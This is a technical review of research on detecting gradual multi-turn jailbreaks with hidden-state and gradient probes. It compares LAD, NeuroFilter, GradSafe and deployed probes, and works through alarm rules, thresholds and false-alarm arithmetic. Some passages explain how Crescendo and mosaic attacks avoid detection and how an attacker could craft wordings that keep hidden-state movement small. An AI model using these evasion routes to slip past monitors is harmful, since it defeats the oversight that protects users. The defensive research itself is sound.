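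Kulkarni concludes that the three-way labels are essential. But the comparison changes both the number of categories and whether the labels apply to single turns or whole conversations. Labeling each turn as either harmful or harmless might have prevented most of the false alarms.

The pivoting label is also the least certain. Kulkarni had three other language models label the turns in 50 of the conversations without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the original labels, corrected for chance, was 0.66 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models identified 65 to 86 percent of the pivoting turns. Kulkarni sees this ambiguity as a reason to use hidden states, which may contain information that is hard to find in the text. But the ambiguity also makes the labels less reliable for judging the detector.

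A triggered defense should act during the pivoting phase. LAD flagged only 22 to 26 percent of the attacks, which had about two pivoting turns each, before the first adversarial turn, and the average warning was less than a third of a turn. Kulkarni then generated 329 conversations with a longer pivoting phase, averaging 6.7 turns. Early detection rose to between 66 percent (Gemma) and 83 percent (Llama 3.1 70B), but the average warning was still only 1.25 to 1.64 turns. An attacker who moves quickly from harmless questions to the harmful one therefore leaves little time for steering, which Kulkarni proposes as a response but has not tested.

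Early detection also depended on the type of attack. With Llama 3.1 70B, LAD gave early warning in 44 percent of gradually escalating attacks, but in only 15 percent of those that misused the model's access to tools, where individual tool requests look much like ordinary work.

The scripts limit what these results can establish. Qwen3-235B generated the attacks and the harmless conversations from different instructions. The attack instructions called for a gradual, subtle change of purpose, while the harmless ones called for safe discussions that could be mistaken for attacks. The two sets may therefore differ in tone or structure in ways unrelated to intent, and XGBoost can use any such difference to classify conversations.

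Replaying the scripts also leaves it unclear which attacks would have worked, because the replies came from Qwen3-235B and not from the models that LAD was monitoring. The source of the replies may matter little for detection, since Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a model's hidden states respond to a replayed script much as they do to a live conversation. However, in the sample attack about cloud monitoring, the scripted assistant refuses just before the user's first message labeled adversarial. A refusal in the history is an easy cue for a detector, and a defense is less needed when the model already refuses. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, examined only successful attacks, and the hidden states in those looked harmless.

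### Movement or conversation length

The five movement features help, but without the hidden state they are a weak detector, catching only 57 to 74 percent of attacks. An even simpler rule flags a conversation once its accumulated drift passes a threshold. It caught 99 to 100 percent of the attacks in a test set from several sources, but also flagged 29 to 62 percent of the harmless conversations. With that many false alarms, attacks and harmless conversations must overlap considerably in how far they drift. Kulkarni describes the drift in attacks as far larger, which may be true on average.

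Another of Kulkarni's analyses suggests that conversation length contributed to the detector's results. It used a version of the detector that still had the turn number as a sixth movement feature and replaced the raw hidden state with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. In XGBoost's measure of how much each input improved its trees, the turn number accounted for 4.6 percent of the total, more than any other input, while all six movement features together accounted for 6.1 percent. About three quarters of their contribution therefore came from the turn number. Such scores divide credit somewhat arbitrarily among related inputs, and accumulated drift also rises with every turn, but the scores don't support the view that movement mattered much more than length.

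The clearest warning about length comes from *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), which also treats a conversation as a path and measures features such as the path's length and directness. It uses text embeddings rather than hidden states of the model under attack. A separate encoder turns each message into a vector independently of the other messages, using either word frequencies or an embedding model.

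One study generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained classifiers to tell the successful attacks from the failed ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.991. But successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight turns allowed, so a classifier could tell them apart well just by counting turns. Removing the turn count from the features barely changed the results, because the length of the path served as a substitute.

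Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to the first six. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It was still 0.61 with only the first two turns, so the shape of the path contains some early information about whether an attack will succeed. The data included no harmless conversations, so the results don't show whether the method can detect attacks. The six-turn test also left out most of the successful attacks, because they had succeeded sooner.

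These results show how easily a path feature can measure length, though they don't prove that LAD does. In the synthetic data, attacks turned toward the harmful goal about 81 percent of the way through, so lateness alone makes a turn more suspicious. In the LMSYS conversations, however, LAD detected 53 to 58 percent of attacks when the conversation had up to ten turns, but only 31 to 42 percent when it had more than 20. False alarms were also rarer in the long conversations, so LAD can't simply have been flagging whatever was long.

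Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal conversation lengths. The most useful version of that test for LAD would compare the detector with and without movement features, using attacks and harmless conversations that have the same number of turns.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can't set a model's hidden states directly but can influence them, because they depend on the text and the attacker writes much of it. Kulkarni's claim that an attacker can change a prompt's wording but can't control how the hidden states respond is therefore too strong. An attacker could try many wordings and keep the ones that move the hidden states only slightly, especially with a copy of the model and the detector.

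LAD's robustness test simulated the result of such a search without carrying one out. It moved the hidden state at each adversarial turn part of the way back toward the previous state:

$$v_t' = (1-\alpha)\,v_t + \alpha\, v_{t-1}$$

In the earlier example, $\alpha = 0.8$ moves the last state from (4, 10) to (4, 5.2), which shrinks the last step from 6 to 1.2. Detection fell below 50 percent only when $\alpha$ reached 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the model. Kulkarni reasons that an attacker who suppressed that much movement would also lose control over the conversation.

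The simulation can't confirm this reasoning, because the model never generated a reply from the altered states. It is unknown whether any message would produce those states, or whether the model would still give a harmful answer. Kulkarni acknowledges that the test did not include attackers who write messages with the detector in mind.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, went further by running their detector against live attackers. They studied leaks of private information, as in the hotel example. For their main test, they generated 80 conversations about insurance, each 20 turns long, including some in which the user tries to extract protected details. They trained a linear probe on the steps between turns in half of the conversations.

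The probe learns a direction $w$, and the detector adds up how far each step goes in that direction. In the notation used for LAD, with $v_0$ for the state before the first message,

$$S_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (v_k - v_{k-1}) \cdot w = (v_t - v_0) \cdot w.$$

The states in between cancel out, so the total depends only on where the hidden state began and where it is now. LAD's accumulated drift depends on the whole path. Das and Fioretto note that their total does not retain the path, which makes their detector closer to a snapshot probe than "activation velocity", their name for the steps, suggests. The two methods also rest on opposite findings, since Das and Fioretto rely on the direction of movement, while Kulkarni found no consistent signal in direction and mainly used the size of the movement.

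On the other half of the staged conversations, the detector flagged every attack within three turns in each of three models. Das and Fioretto then used GPT-4o mini to run Crescendo and two other automated attacks live against assistants equipped with the detector. With the threshold chosen on the staged conversations, the detector took up to seven turns to flag all the attacks. Lowering the threshold to zero, so that any net movement in the suspicious direction raised an alarm, reduced this to five turns for Crescendo and GOAT, another attack in which a language model plays the user. The lower threshold also somewhat lengthened a false alarm in one harmless conversation.

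This is better evidence than replay alone, because the attackers wrote their messages in response to the assistant. The test set was small, though, and the attackers knew nothing about the detector. They also sought only the same few protected details that the training conversations had covered, so the detector may not work well on other subjects. When Das and Fioretto trained one single-prompt probe for insurance and another for appointment scheduling, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, although both concerned privacy. A probe trained on general jailbreaks never exceeded 65 percent accuracy on the single-prompt insurance requests, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

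A harder test used mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterward, much as the hotel conversation does. The dataset contained 450 of these attacks and 450 harmless conversations, with some of them reserved for testing. Accuracy passed 80 percent after three turns and peaked above 90 percent for all six models. It was lower than on the insurance conversations, perhaps because the attacks covered many kinds of harm, from hate speech to criminal advice.

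### Warnings during the reply

LAD and NeuroFilter both decide before the model starts to answer. *AERIC* (2026) describes a detector that reads the hidden state at every token of the reply for signs that harmful text is about to begin. It raises the risk score when the reply moves away from safe answers to the same prompt, lowers it when the reply looks supportive or cautious, and smooths the result over successive tokens. Its ROC-AUC was 0.71 to 0.72 on DiaSafety, a set of chatbot replies whose harm often depends on context, and 0.83 to 0.86 on a set of harmful advice. On Qwen3-8B, it slowed generation by only about 2 percent. Neither data set consists of gradual jailbreaks, so the results show only that hidden states can help rank subtly harmful replies. A warning during the reply could still stop an answer partway, but a defense that steers from the first token would need the warning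 before the reply begins.

### Training on other conversations

When trained only on the synthetic conversations, LAD flagged 99.1 percent of the harmless conversations from LMSYS. Across the four models tested, the rate was 97 to 99 percent. The detector had apparently learned what Qwen3-235B's harmless conversations look like and flagged nearly everything else as an attack. Sheta and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Their gradient detector performed much better when the harmless chats were synthetic than when they came from WildChat.

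Kulkarni therefore trained LAD on a mix of the synthetic conversations, 1,200 conversations from LMSYS, and 300 from SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks that use seven strategies, such as role play and changes of topic. On a test set from the same three sources, the detector for Qwen 2.5 32B caught 89.4 percent of the attacks and flagged 2.4 percent of the harmless conversations. The detectors for the other three models caught 85.3 to 87.7 percent of the attacks and flagged 2.8 to 4.0 percent of the harmless conversations.

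The detector needed every one of these sources. Kulkarni removed one at a time from training and tested on the one removed:

- Without LMSYS, the detector flagged every LMSYS conversation, harmful or harmless.
- Without SafeDialBench, it detected none of the SafeDialBench attacks.
- Without the synthetic conversations, it detected 18 to 55 percent of the synthetic attacks, with false alarms on 12 to 48 percent of the synthetic harmless conversations.

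One explanation is that the sources contain different kinds of attack. Another is that the detector partly learns to recognize which source a conversation came from. In the training data, 79 percent of the synthetic conversations and all of the SafeDialBench ones were attacks, while 79 percent of the LMSYS conversations were harmless. A rule that labeled everything from LMSYS harmless and everything else an attack would correctly classify about 81 percent of the training conversations without detecting intent.

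LAD does more than recognize where a conversation came from. On the synthetic test set, where the source doesn't reveal which conversations are attacks, the Qwen detector caught 95.5 percent of attacks with a 2.0 percent false alarm rate. Its perfect score on SafeDialBench is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations, because that set contains no harmless ones.

The combined false-positive rate is also hard to reconcile with the separate results. For Qwen, Kulkarni reports false alarms on 5.4 percent of the 634 harmless LMSYS test conversations, or about 34. Even if every synthetic conversation in the combined set were harmless, those 34 would be 2.4 percent of the set's harmless conversations. Many of the synthetic conversations are attacks, so the true combined rate for that detector must be higher than 2.4 percent. Kulkarni describes two versions of the classifier,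 one of which first compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers, and the figures may come from different versions.

A detector trained on one model does not transfer to another either. Hidden states in different models can have different sizes, and their numbers have different meanings, so Kulkarni tested transfer with the movement features alone. The average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 50 percent. Each new model therefore needs its own labeled conversations and detector. Retraining takes less than 30 seconds once the hidden states are stored, so most of the work is collecting and labeling the conversations.

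### Comparison with text filters

On the combined test set, Kulkarni compared LAD with three ready-made safety filters and two simple text classifiers trained on the same conversations. The text classifiers use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears and gives rare words more weight. The rates are for whole conversations.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
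|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| LLM Guard | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 95.2% | 76.3% |
| TF-IDF | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| TF-IDF with added text features | 93.8% | 46.3% |
| LAD (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 89.4% | 2.4% |

PromptGuard and LLM Guard barely distinguish attacks from harmless conversations here. Lakera Guard catches more attacks than LAD, but it would be unusable at this setting because it flags three quarters of the harmless conversations.

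The comparison with the ready-made filters heavily favors LAD because LAD had trained on conversations from the same three sources and the filters had not. Without such training, LAD flagged nearly all of the harmless LMSYS conversations, more than any filter in the table did. The harmless synthetic conversations also deliberately use security jargon, which is likely to set off a filter that looks for suspicious words.

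The TF-IDF classifiers are a fairer comparison because they were trained on the same data as LAD, and LAD produced far fewer false alarms than they did. This is good evidence that hidden states contain more useful information than word counts. But a language model trained to read the whole conversation would be a much stronger baseline than a word count, so the result doesn't show that hidden states contain more useful information than the text itself.

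### What the LMSYS labels measure

LMSYS is the only part of LAD's evaluation with real users, and detection was much lower there. Even with LMSYS conversations in the training data, LAD detected 47 to 71 percent of the attacks. The detectors for all four models missed the same 32 of the 166 attacks in the test set. Kulkarni attributes the gap to a different style of attack, in which users in these 2023 conversations tended to try harmful requests early and with little planning. The first adversarial turn came on average 26 percent of the way through, compared with 81 percent in the synthetic attacks.

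However, "attack" means something different in this part of the data. Kulkarni took the labels from the per-message moderation results in LMSYS and counted a conversation as adversarial if it contained flagged messages. Moderation can flag a sexual or violent message even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak. It can also miss a gradual attack because it rates each message separately, in which case LAD could be penalized for detecting the attack.

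The 47 to 71 percent figure therefore measures how often LAD agrees with a text filter about openly objectionable messages, and is almost no evidence of how well it detects gradual jailbreaks by real users. The false-positive rate is more informative, since most unflagged conversations are probably harmless. It was roughly 5 to 7 percent in the separate LMSYS results, well above the 0.5 to 2 percent on synthetic conversations, and LAD achieved it only after training on more than a thousand conversations from the same site.

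## Tests against real conversations

Kulkarni's detector flagged nearly every real conversation until it was trained on some. In September 2026, Sheta and colleagues reported a similar failure in a detector that uses gradients instead of hidden states. It separated human-written attacks almost perfectly from synthetic harmless conversations, but much less accurately from real harmless ones. On the main model tested, its performance got even worse when it was given more of the conversation.

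A layer's gradient is the change to its weights that would make a given reply more likely. It combines the hidden states entering the layer with an error signal passed back from the output, so it depends on hidden states, but a finding about one may not hold for the other. The study is relevant to hidden-state probes mainly because Sheta and colleagues kept the scoring method fixed while changing the amount of context and the source of the harmless conversations, both of which could also affect a probe.

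### A score for each window

The score comes from *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a method for single prompts. It puts the word "Sure" after a prompt, as if the model had agreed to help, and computes the gradient for that reply. Xie and colleagues found that, in a model trained to refuse, harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain parts of the network. They located those parts using only two harmful and two harmless prompts.

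The average gradient of the harmful prompts becomes a stored unsafe direction, $g_{\text{unsafe}}$. For a new text $x$, the score is the cosine between that direction and the gradient that the text induces:

$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to "Sure" as a reply to $x$, and $\theta_S$ is the selected part of the weights. The method relies on safety training. On XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts, the method's average precision (another measure of ranking) was 0.936 with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 0.574 with the version without safety training. Random scores would give about 0.44.

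To score a conversation, Sheta and colleagues dropped the model's replies and slid a window over the user's messages $h_1, \ldots, h_m$. A window of size $W$ ends at message $t$ and includes up to $W-1$ messages before it. The conversation gets the highest score of any window:

$$S_W = \max_{1 \le t \le m} S\big(h_{\max(1,\,t-W+1)}, \ldots, h_t\big)$$

With $W = 3$, the hotel conversation has four windows: the first message, the first two, the first three and the last three. The detector flags the guest if any window scores high enough. With $W = 1$, the detector scores every message alone. In a separate full-history setting, the researchers joined all the user's messages and scored the result once.

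### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

The attacks were the 537 conversations in MHJ, and the main model was Llama 3.1 8B. For the synthetic comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 183 harmless conversations about cooking, travel and similar subjects. For the realistic comparison, Sheta and colleagues used 2,000 WildChat conversations, matched to the attacks in length. With three-message windows, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the WildChat ones.

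The threshold transferred even less well to real conversations. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the synthetic comparison, where it flagged 8.7 percent of harmless conversations. On WildChat, it flagged 90.85 percent of them. The reported F1 implies that this threshold caught about 98 percent of the attacks, so the detector flagged nearly everything on real traffic.

Choosing a new threshold on WildChat brings only limited improvement. When the threshold flags 10 percent of the harmless conversations, three-message windows catch 40 percent of the attacks and single messages catch 51 percent.

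Conversation length may explain some of the drop. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns, well below the average for MHJ attacks. Under the maximum rule, a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score, so length helped the attacks stand out regardless of intent. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that clean content and short conversations both inflate performance on the synthetic set, but they don't separate the two effects. The maximum rule can't explain the whole drop, because full-history scoring doesn't use a maximum and still fell from 0.98 to 0.74.

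The researchers kept the jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample because real traffic includes them, so some of the alarms counted as false may be correct. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which also draws on WildChat, excluded conversations that the metadata tags as adversarial or explicit. Running the detector with and without those conversations would show how much they affect the false-alarm rate.

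Mislabeled conversations probably don't explain the whole drop. Even if the truly harmless WildChat conversations were as easy to separate from attacks as the synthetic ones, and every mislabeled conversation outscored every attack, more than a fifth of the sample would have to be mislabeled to bring the ROC-AUC down to 0.76.

Other detectors have kept more of their performance on real conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the attacks in a benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT sessions. One neural detector flagged 11.6 or 20 percent, depending on the version of the benchmark. A variant trained to ignore the surface style of different conversation families flagged none, as did a simpler formula. This was an easier test because the researchers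 had removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords. A detector can also reach zero false alarms by giving low scores to anything unfamiliar, including attacks.

Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on the same user messages for comparison. Its ROC-AUC was 0.45 with three-message windows and 0.44 with the full history, slightly worse than random guessing. Its best F1 score, 0.349, is what a detector would get by flagging every conversation.

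The researchers attribute this to the task, because Llama Guard classifies prompts and replies by type of harm, and their test left out the replies. WildChat's content may also contribute, since its openly violent or sexual requests could well score higher than carefully worded attacks. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how well a text monitor would do with the whole conversation.

### Dilution

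The table gives the ROC-AUC for different window sizes, always against the WildChat conversations. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks.

| User messages scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Full history | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

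For the MHJ attacks on Llama, single messages worked best. They beat three-message windows by 0.049 (95 percent confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Single messages also beat three- and seven-message windows for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to compare. In conversations with seven or more user messages, single messages scored 0.862 and the full history scored 0.741.

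Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages add gradients that point elsewhere and pull the total away from the unsafe direction. Suppose every message contributed a gradient of the same length, the harmful message's gradient pointed exactly along the unsafe direction, and all the others were at right angles to it and to each other. The total's cosine with the unsafe direction would be 1 for the harmful message alone, $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in a window of three and $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ in a window of seven. Real gradients don't add up this simply, because the model processes the joined text as a whole. Sheta and colleagues infer dilution from the window results rather than testing it directly, which would mean adding harmless messages to a harmful one and tracking its score.

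The explanation also assumes that one message stands out, and in MHJ that may often be true. The data set classes 146 of the 537 attacks as direct requests, and others rely on injected instructions or unusual output formats. An attack like this can take several turns without being gradual in the sense that every message looks harmless. (Oddly, direct requests were the hardest tactic to detect with single messages, at 0.762, compared with 0.904 for injection.)

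*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) found the opposite order in attacks on AI agents. Its data set was designed to spread the evidence of an attack over several turns. Text classifiers that read one turn at a time had an F1 of at most 0.26, and a three-turn window did better. The best window seems to depend on how an attack spreads its evidence, which a defender can't know beforehand.

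On Qwen2.5 7B, the gradient detector was close to chance at every window size. Full-history scoring performed best, and Sheta and colleagues conclude that the dilution account does not extend to this model. However, the reversal is weak. The confidence intervals for single-message and full-history scoring overlap, and at a 10 percent false-positive rate, single-message scoring catches more attacks (14.5 percent against 9.7 percent). Because the detector picks up so little signal on this model, these results provide little evidence on whether context dilutes that signal.

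The failure on Qwen is still a problem for the method. Sheta and colleagues built a separate unsafe direction for Qwen, so reusing Llama's direction can't explain the failure. They suggest that the gradients relevant to safety may have a different structure in Qwen. The example prompts may also have been a poor choice, since Xie and colleagues found that results varied with the harmful prompts used to build the direction.

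### Crescendo attacks that succeeded

When the detector scored single messages, it did no better than chance at identifying successful Crescendo attacks. With three-message windows, the ROC-AUC was 0.31, so the attacks usually scored as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The attacker had not tried to evade this detector. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix this, because the detector would then miss the MHJ attacks.

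Sheta and colleagues read the successful conversations to find out why the detector missed them. The user's language usually stays neutral and formal as the subject narrows, and the harmful content typically appears in the model's reply, which the detector never receives. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that hidden states during Crescendo answers can also look harmless. The attack therefore seems to avoid two different internal signals when harm is measured against single prompts.

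In a secondary analysis, the researchers replaced each of the 51 Crescendo runs that broke off with its original harmful request, stated openly in a single prompt. Adding these prompts to the successful attacks raised the single-message ROC-AUC from 0.502 to 0.586, which implies a value of about 0.83 for the 51 requests alone. The detector could recognize many harmful goals when the user stated them outright, but not when Crescendo spread them over a conversation.

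The figures below 0.5 may partly reflect conversation length, because the WildChat sample matched the length of MHJ conversations, not Crescendo ones. Successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1 user messages, while 63 percent of the WildChat conversations had more than three. The maximum rule gave those longer conversations more chances to score high, which could have lowered the attacks' ranking. Full-history scoring takes no maximum and still gave 0.32, so the maximum rule probably doesn't fully explain the low ranking.

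### Three remedies that failed

Sheta and colleagues tried to repair the three-message detector in three ways, and each lowered its ROC-AUC:

- Subtracting or normalizing by a baseline computed from the context reduced it from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717.
- Removing directions typical of harmless conversations reduced it from 0.779 to 0.704 in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations.
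- Building the unsafe direction from multi-turn examples reduced it from 0.781 to 0.751 in a pilot with 20 of each.

The researchers conclude that attacks and harmless conversations overlap in the gradients, so removing the harmless part also removes evidence of harm. This explanation is plausible for the subtraction and the removed directions. The pilot with multi-turn examples comes closest to testing whether a detector needs to learn from whole conversations, but it is too small to support much of a conclusion.

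### Why movement between turns might still help

Movement features helped Kulkarni's detector, LAD, and extra context hurt Sheta and colleagues' detector, but the two comparisons tested different things. Both versions of LAD used hidden states from the whole conversation, and only one also measured accumulated drift. Sheta and colleagues varied the accumulated context and didn't measure movement.

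*Peak + Accumulation* combines the scores of separate turns. It flagged 1.2 percent of 10,000 WildChat conversations and caught 90.8 percent of 588 attacks. Its scores come from matching suspicious phrases, so it could miss an attack worded like an ordinary conversation. In 15 of the 54 attacks it missed, harmless opening turns had diluted the score by lowering the share of turns that matched.

Findings still conflict on whether earlier turns help a detector, and differences in training data may explain much of the conflict. GradSafe's unsafe direction comes from single prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe on single exchanges. On Llama models, both detectors caught less harm as the history grew. Husieva and Alvarez fitted a direction to whole conversations, and it generally worked best with the full history. A detector may need training examples of harm late in a conversation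 before the earlier turns become useful. But these studies also used different attacks and harmless data, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The missing replies could also explain why more context didn't help with Crescendo. Crescendo messages refer to those replies, so without them a longer window may contain only several vague questions. It is less clear why their absence would make detection worse. Including them could hurt too, since in one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacks the replies made the final answer look more harmless.

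It may also be that movement helps mainly on staged data, since Kulkarni measured LAD's gain on synthetic conversations. When Ozmen and Majumdar cut attacks to equal length, no group of path features was reliably useful across all four combinations of text encoder and classifier. This evidence is indirect because they were predicting which attacks would succeed, but it suggests that signals of movement can be fragile.

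To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could run live Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and pair them with WildChat conversations of the same length. The original WildChat replies came mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the tested model would have to write new replies to keep a detector from separating the two groups by which model wrote them. Some of the users' follow-up messages would then fit the new replies poorly, and the researchers would need to check that the detector wasn't relying on that mismatch.

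They would then train one classifier on hidden states and another on gradients from the same conversations. They would test each with different numbers of earlier turns, with and without the replies, and with and without the movement features. They would set the thresholds on one sample of real conversations and measure false alarms on another. If both classifiers got worse with more context even with the replies included, dilution would be a problem for hidden-state probes too. If only the gradient classifier got worse, the problem would be specific to gradients. If movement features did not improve detection at equal lengths, a snapshot probe trained on whole conversations would be the simpler choice.

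## When a score becomes a trigger: alarm rules and deployed probes

To turn a probe's scores into a trigger, a designer has to choose a rule for combining them, a threshold, and an action to take when the combined score passes the threshold. The combining rule alone can make a detector unusable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe missed 63 percent of multi-turn attacks when they averaged its scores over the input. When they smoothed the scores and took the maximum instead, the probe missed only 5 percent but flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations.

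### Five rules for combining scores

Write $s_t$ for the score of turn $t$. The maximum rule, which LAD uses, keeps the highest score so far. The running mean gives every turn so far the same weight. An exponential average gives recent turns more weight, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly older turns lose theirs:

$$M_t = \max(s_1,\ldots,s_t), \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i, \qquad E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

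Yan and colleagues' cumulative sum, $G_t$, again uses the harmless average $\kappa$. A recurrent rule instead learns from labeled conversations how to update a stored state $r_t$:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + s_t - \kappa), \qquad r_t = \tanh(W r_{t-1} + U s_t + b)$$

Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The input can be the whole hidden state instead of a score, and $r_t$ can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1.

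The table shows all five rules applied to one invented conversation, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\kappa = 0.25$ and recurrent weights of 0.8, 1 and −0.3. Every running value starts at zero.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Threshold | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Turn 3 |
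| Running mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.5 | None |
| Exponential average | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.5 | Turn 7 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.6 | Turn 6 |
| Recurrent state | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.5 | Turn 8 |

The maximum rule fires on the jump at turn 3, before the steady rise begins. If that jump had come from an odd phrase in an otherwise harmless conversation, only this rule would have raised a false alarm. The cumulative sum fires once several moderate scores have added up, and the exponential average fires one turn later.

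The running mean never fires because the low-scoring opening turns keep pulling it down, and an attacker could add more of them. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found averaging the risk of separate turns inherently insufficient. The paper also describes the score in *THRD* as a composite that gives older turns less weight, much like the exponential average.

The recurrent rule fires last here only because of its invented weights. A trained rule could learn to treat a steady rise differently from a jump followed by a retreat, though it could also learn to count turns. The thresholds are just as arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the running mean would fire at turn 8. A fair comparison would set each threshold so that all five rules raise false alarms in the same share of harmless conversations.

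### False alarms in long conversations and rare attacks

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of $p$ per turn gives a harmless conversation of $n$ turns the following chance of at least one false alarm under the maximum rule:

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With a rate of 1 percent per turn, this gives 18.2 percent over 20 turns. To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 1 percent, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.05 percent.

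However, turns in the same conversation aren't independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without an assumption about how the errors are related, the rate can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$, capped at 1. In the 20-turn example, it ranges from 1 percent, if a conversation with one false alarm has one at every turn, to 20 percent, if no conversation has more than one.

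Real errors probably cluster, because a nurse who asks about overdoses will use alarming words in many messages. Suppose one harmless conversation in ten is about such a subject, and the probe wrongly flags 10 percent of the turns in those conversations and none elsewhere. The average is still 1 percent per turn, but only 8.8 percent of 20-turn conversations now get a false alarm. All of the false alarms fall in conversations about sensitive subjects, and 88 percent of those conversations get at least one. Clustering therefore lowers the overall rate in this example but makes the defense nearly useless for people with a professional interest in the subject.

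The rarity of attacks is a separate problem. Kulkarni reports that LAD on Qwen catches 89.4 percent of attacks and flags 2.4 percent of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a million conversations contain 100 attacks, and a detector with those rates catches about 89 of them. It also flags about 24,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about 0.4 percent of its alarms are real.

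The attack rate here is invented, but even if attacks were ten times as common, 96 percent of the alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real at the original rate, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

How much this matters depends on what the alarm does. If it starts steering, 24,000 harmless users get an altered reply so that the system can act on 89 attacks. If it only sends the conversation to a better classifier, the main burden is extra computation. If that classifier confirmed every attack and wrongly upheld 1 percent of the false alarms, 240 false alarms would remain, and about 27 percent of the upheld alarms would be real.

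### High ROC-AUC without a usable alarm

A probe with a high ROC-AUC can still miss every attack at such low false-positive rates. Suppose 8 out of 100 harmless conversations score higher than every attack and the other 92 score lower than every attack. The ROC-AUC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8 of the harmless conversations catches no attacks.

Gao found something close to this in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B read a tool result that contained planted instructions, and a probe used the agent's hidden states to predict whether it would follow them. The probe's ROC-AUC for single attempts was 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases, each with ten planned attempts at the same task, and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5 percent of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the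 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

Part of the gap comes from evaluating whole cases instead of single attempts. Each case gives the probe up to ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. The sample is also small, and Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases. But a defense that allows repeated attempts would face the same problem, which the ROC-AUC for single attempts doesn't reflect.

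A threshold can also fail on new data. For another version of the probe that read only the last token, Gao set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent, but the false-alarm rate on the test cases was 18.7 percent. Gao estimates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate at least that high would occur about 0.2 percent of the time, so the two sets probably differed. A chatbot's traffic also changes as new users arrive and existing users find new uses for it.

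Even setting the threshold requires a minimum number of harmless conversations. Suppose a designer uses the highest score among $m$ independent harmless conversations as the threshold. If a level exists that 5 percent of all harmless conversations exceed, the chance that all $m$ fall below it is $0.95^m$. This drops below 5 percent at $m = 59$. In general, to be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ (here a rate, not the weight in the exponential average), the designer needs

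$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

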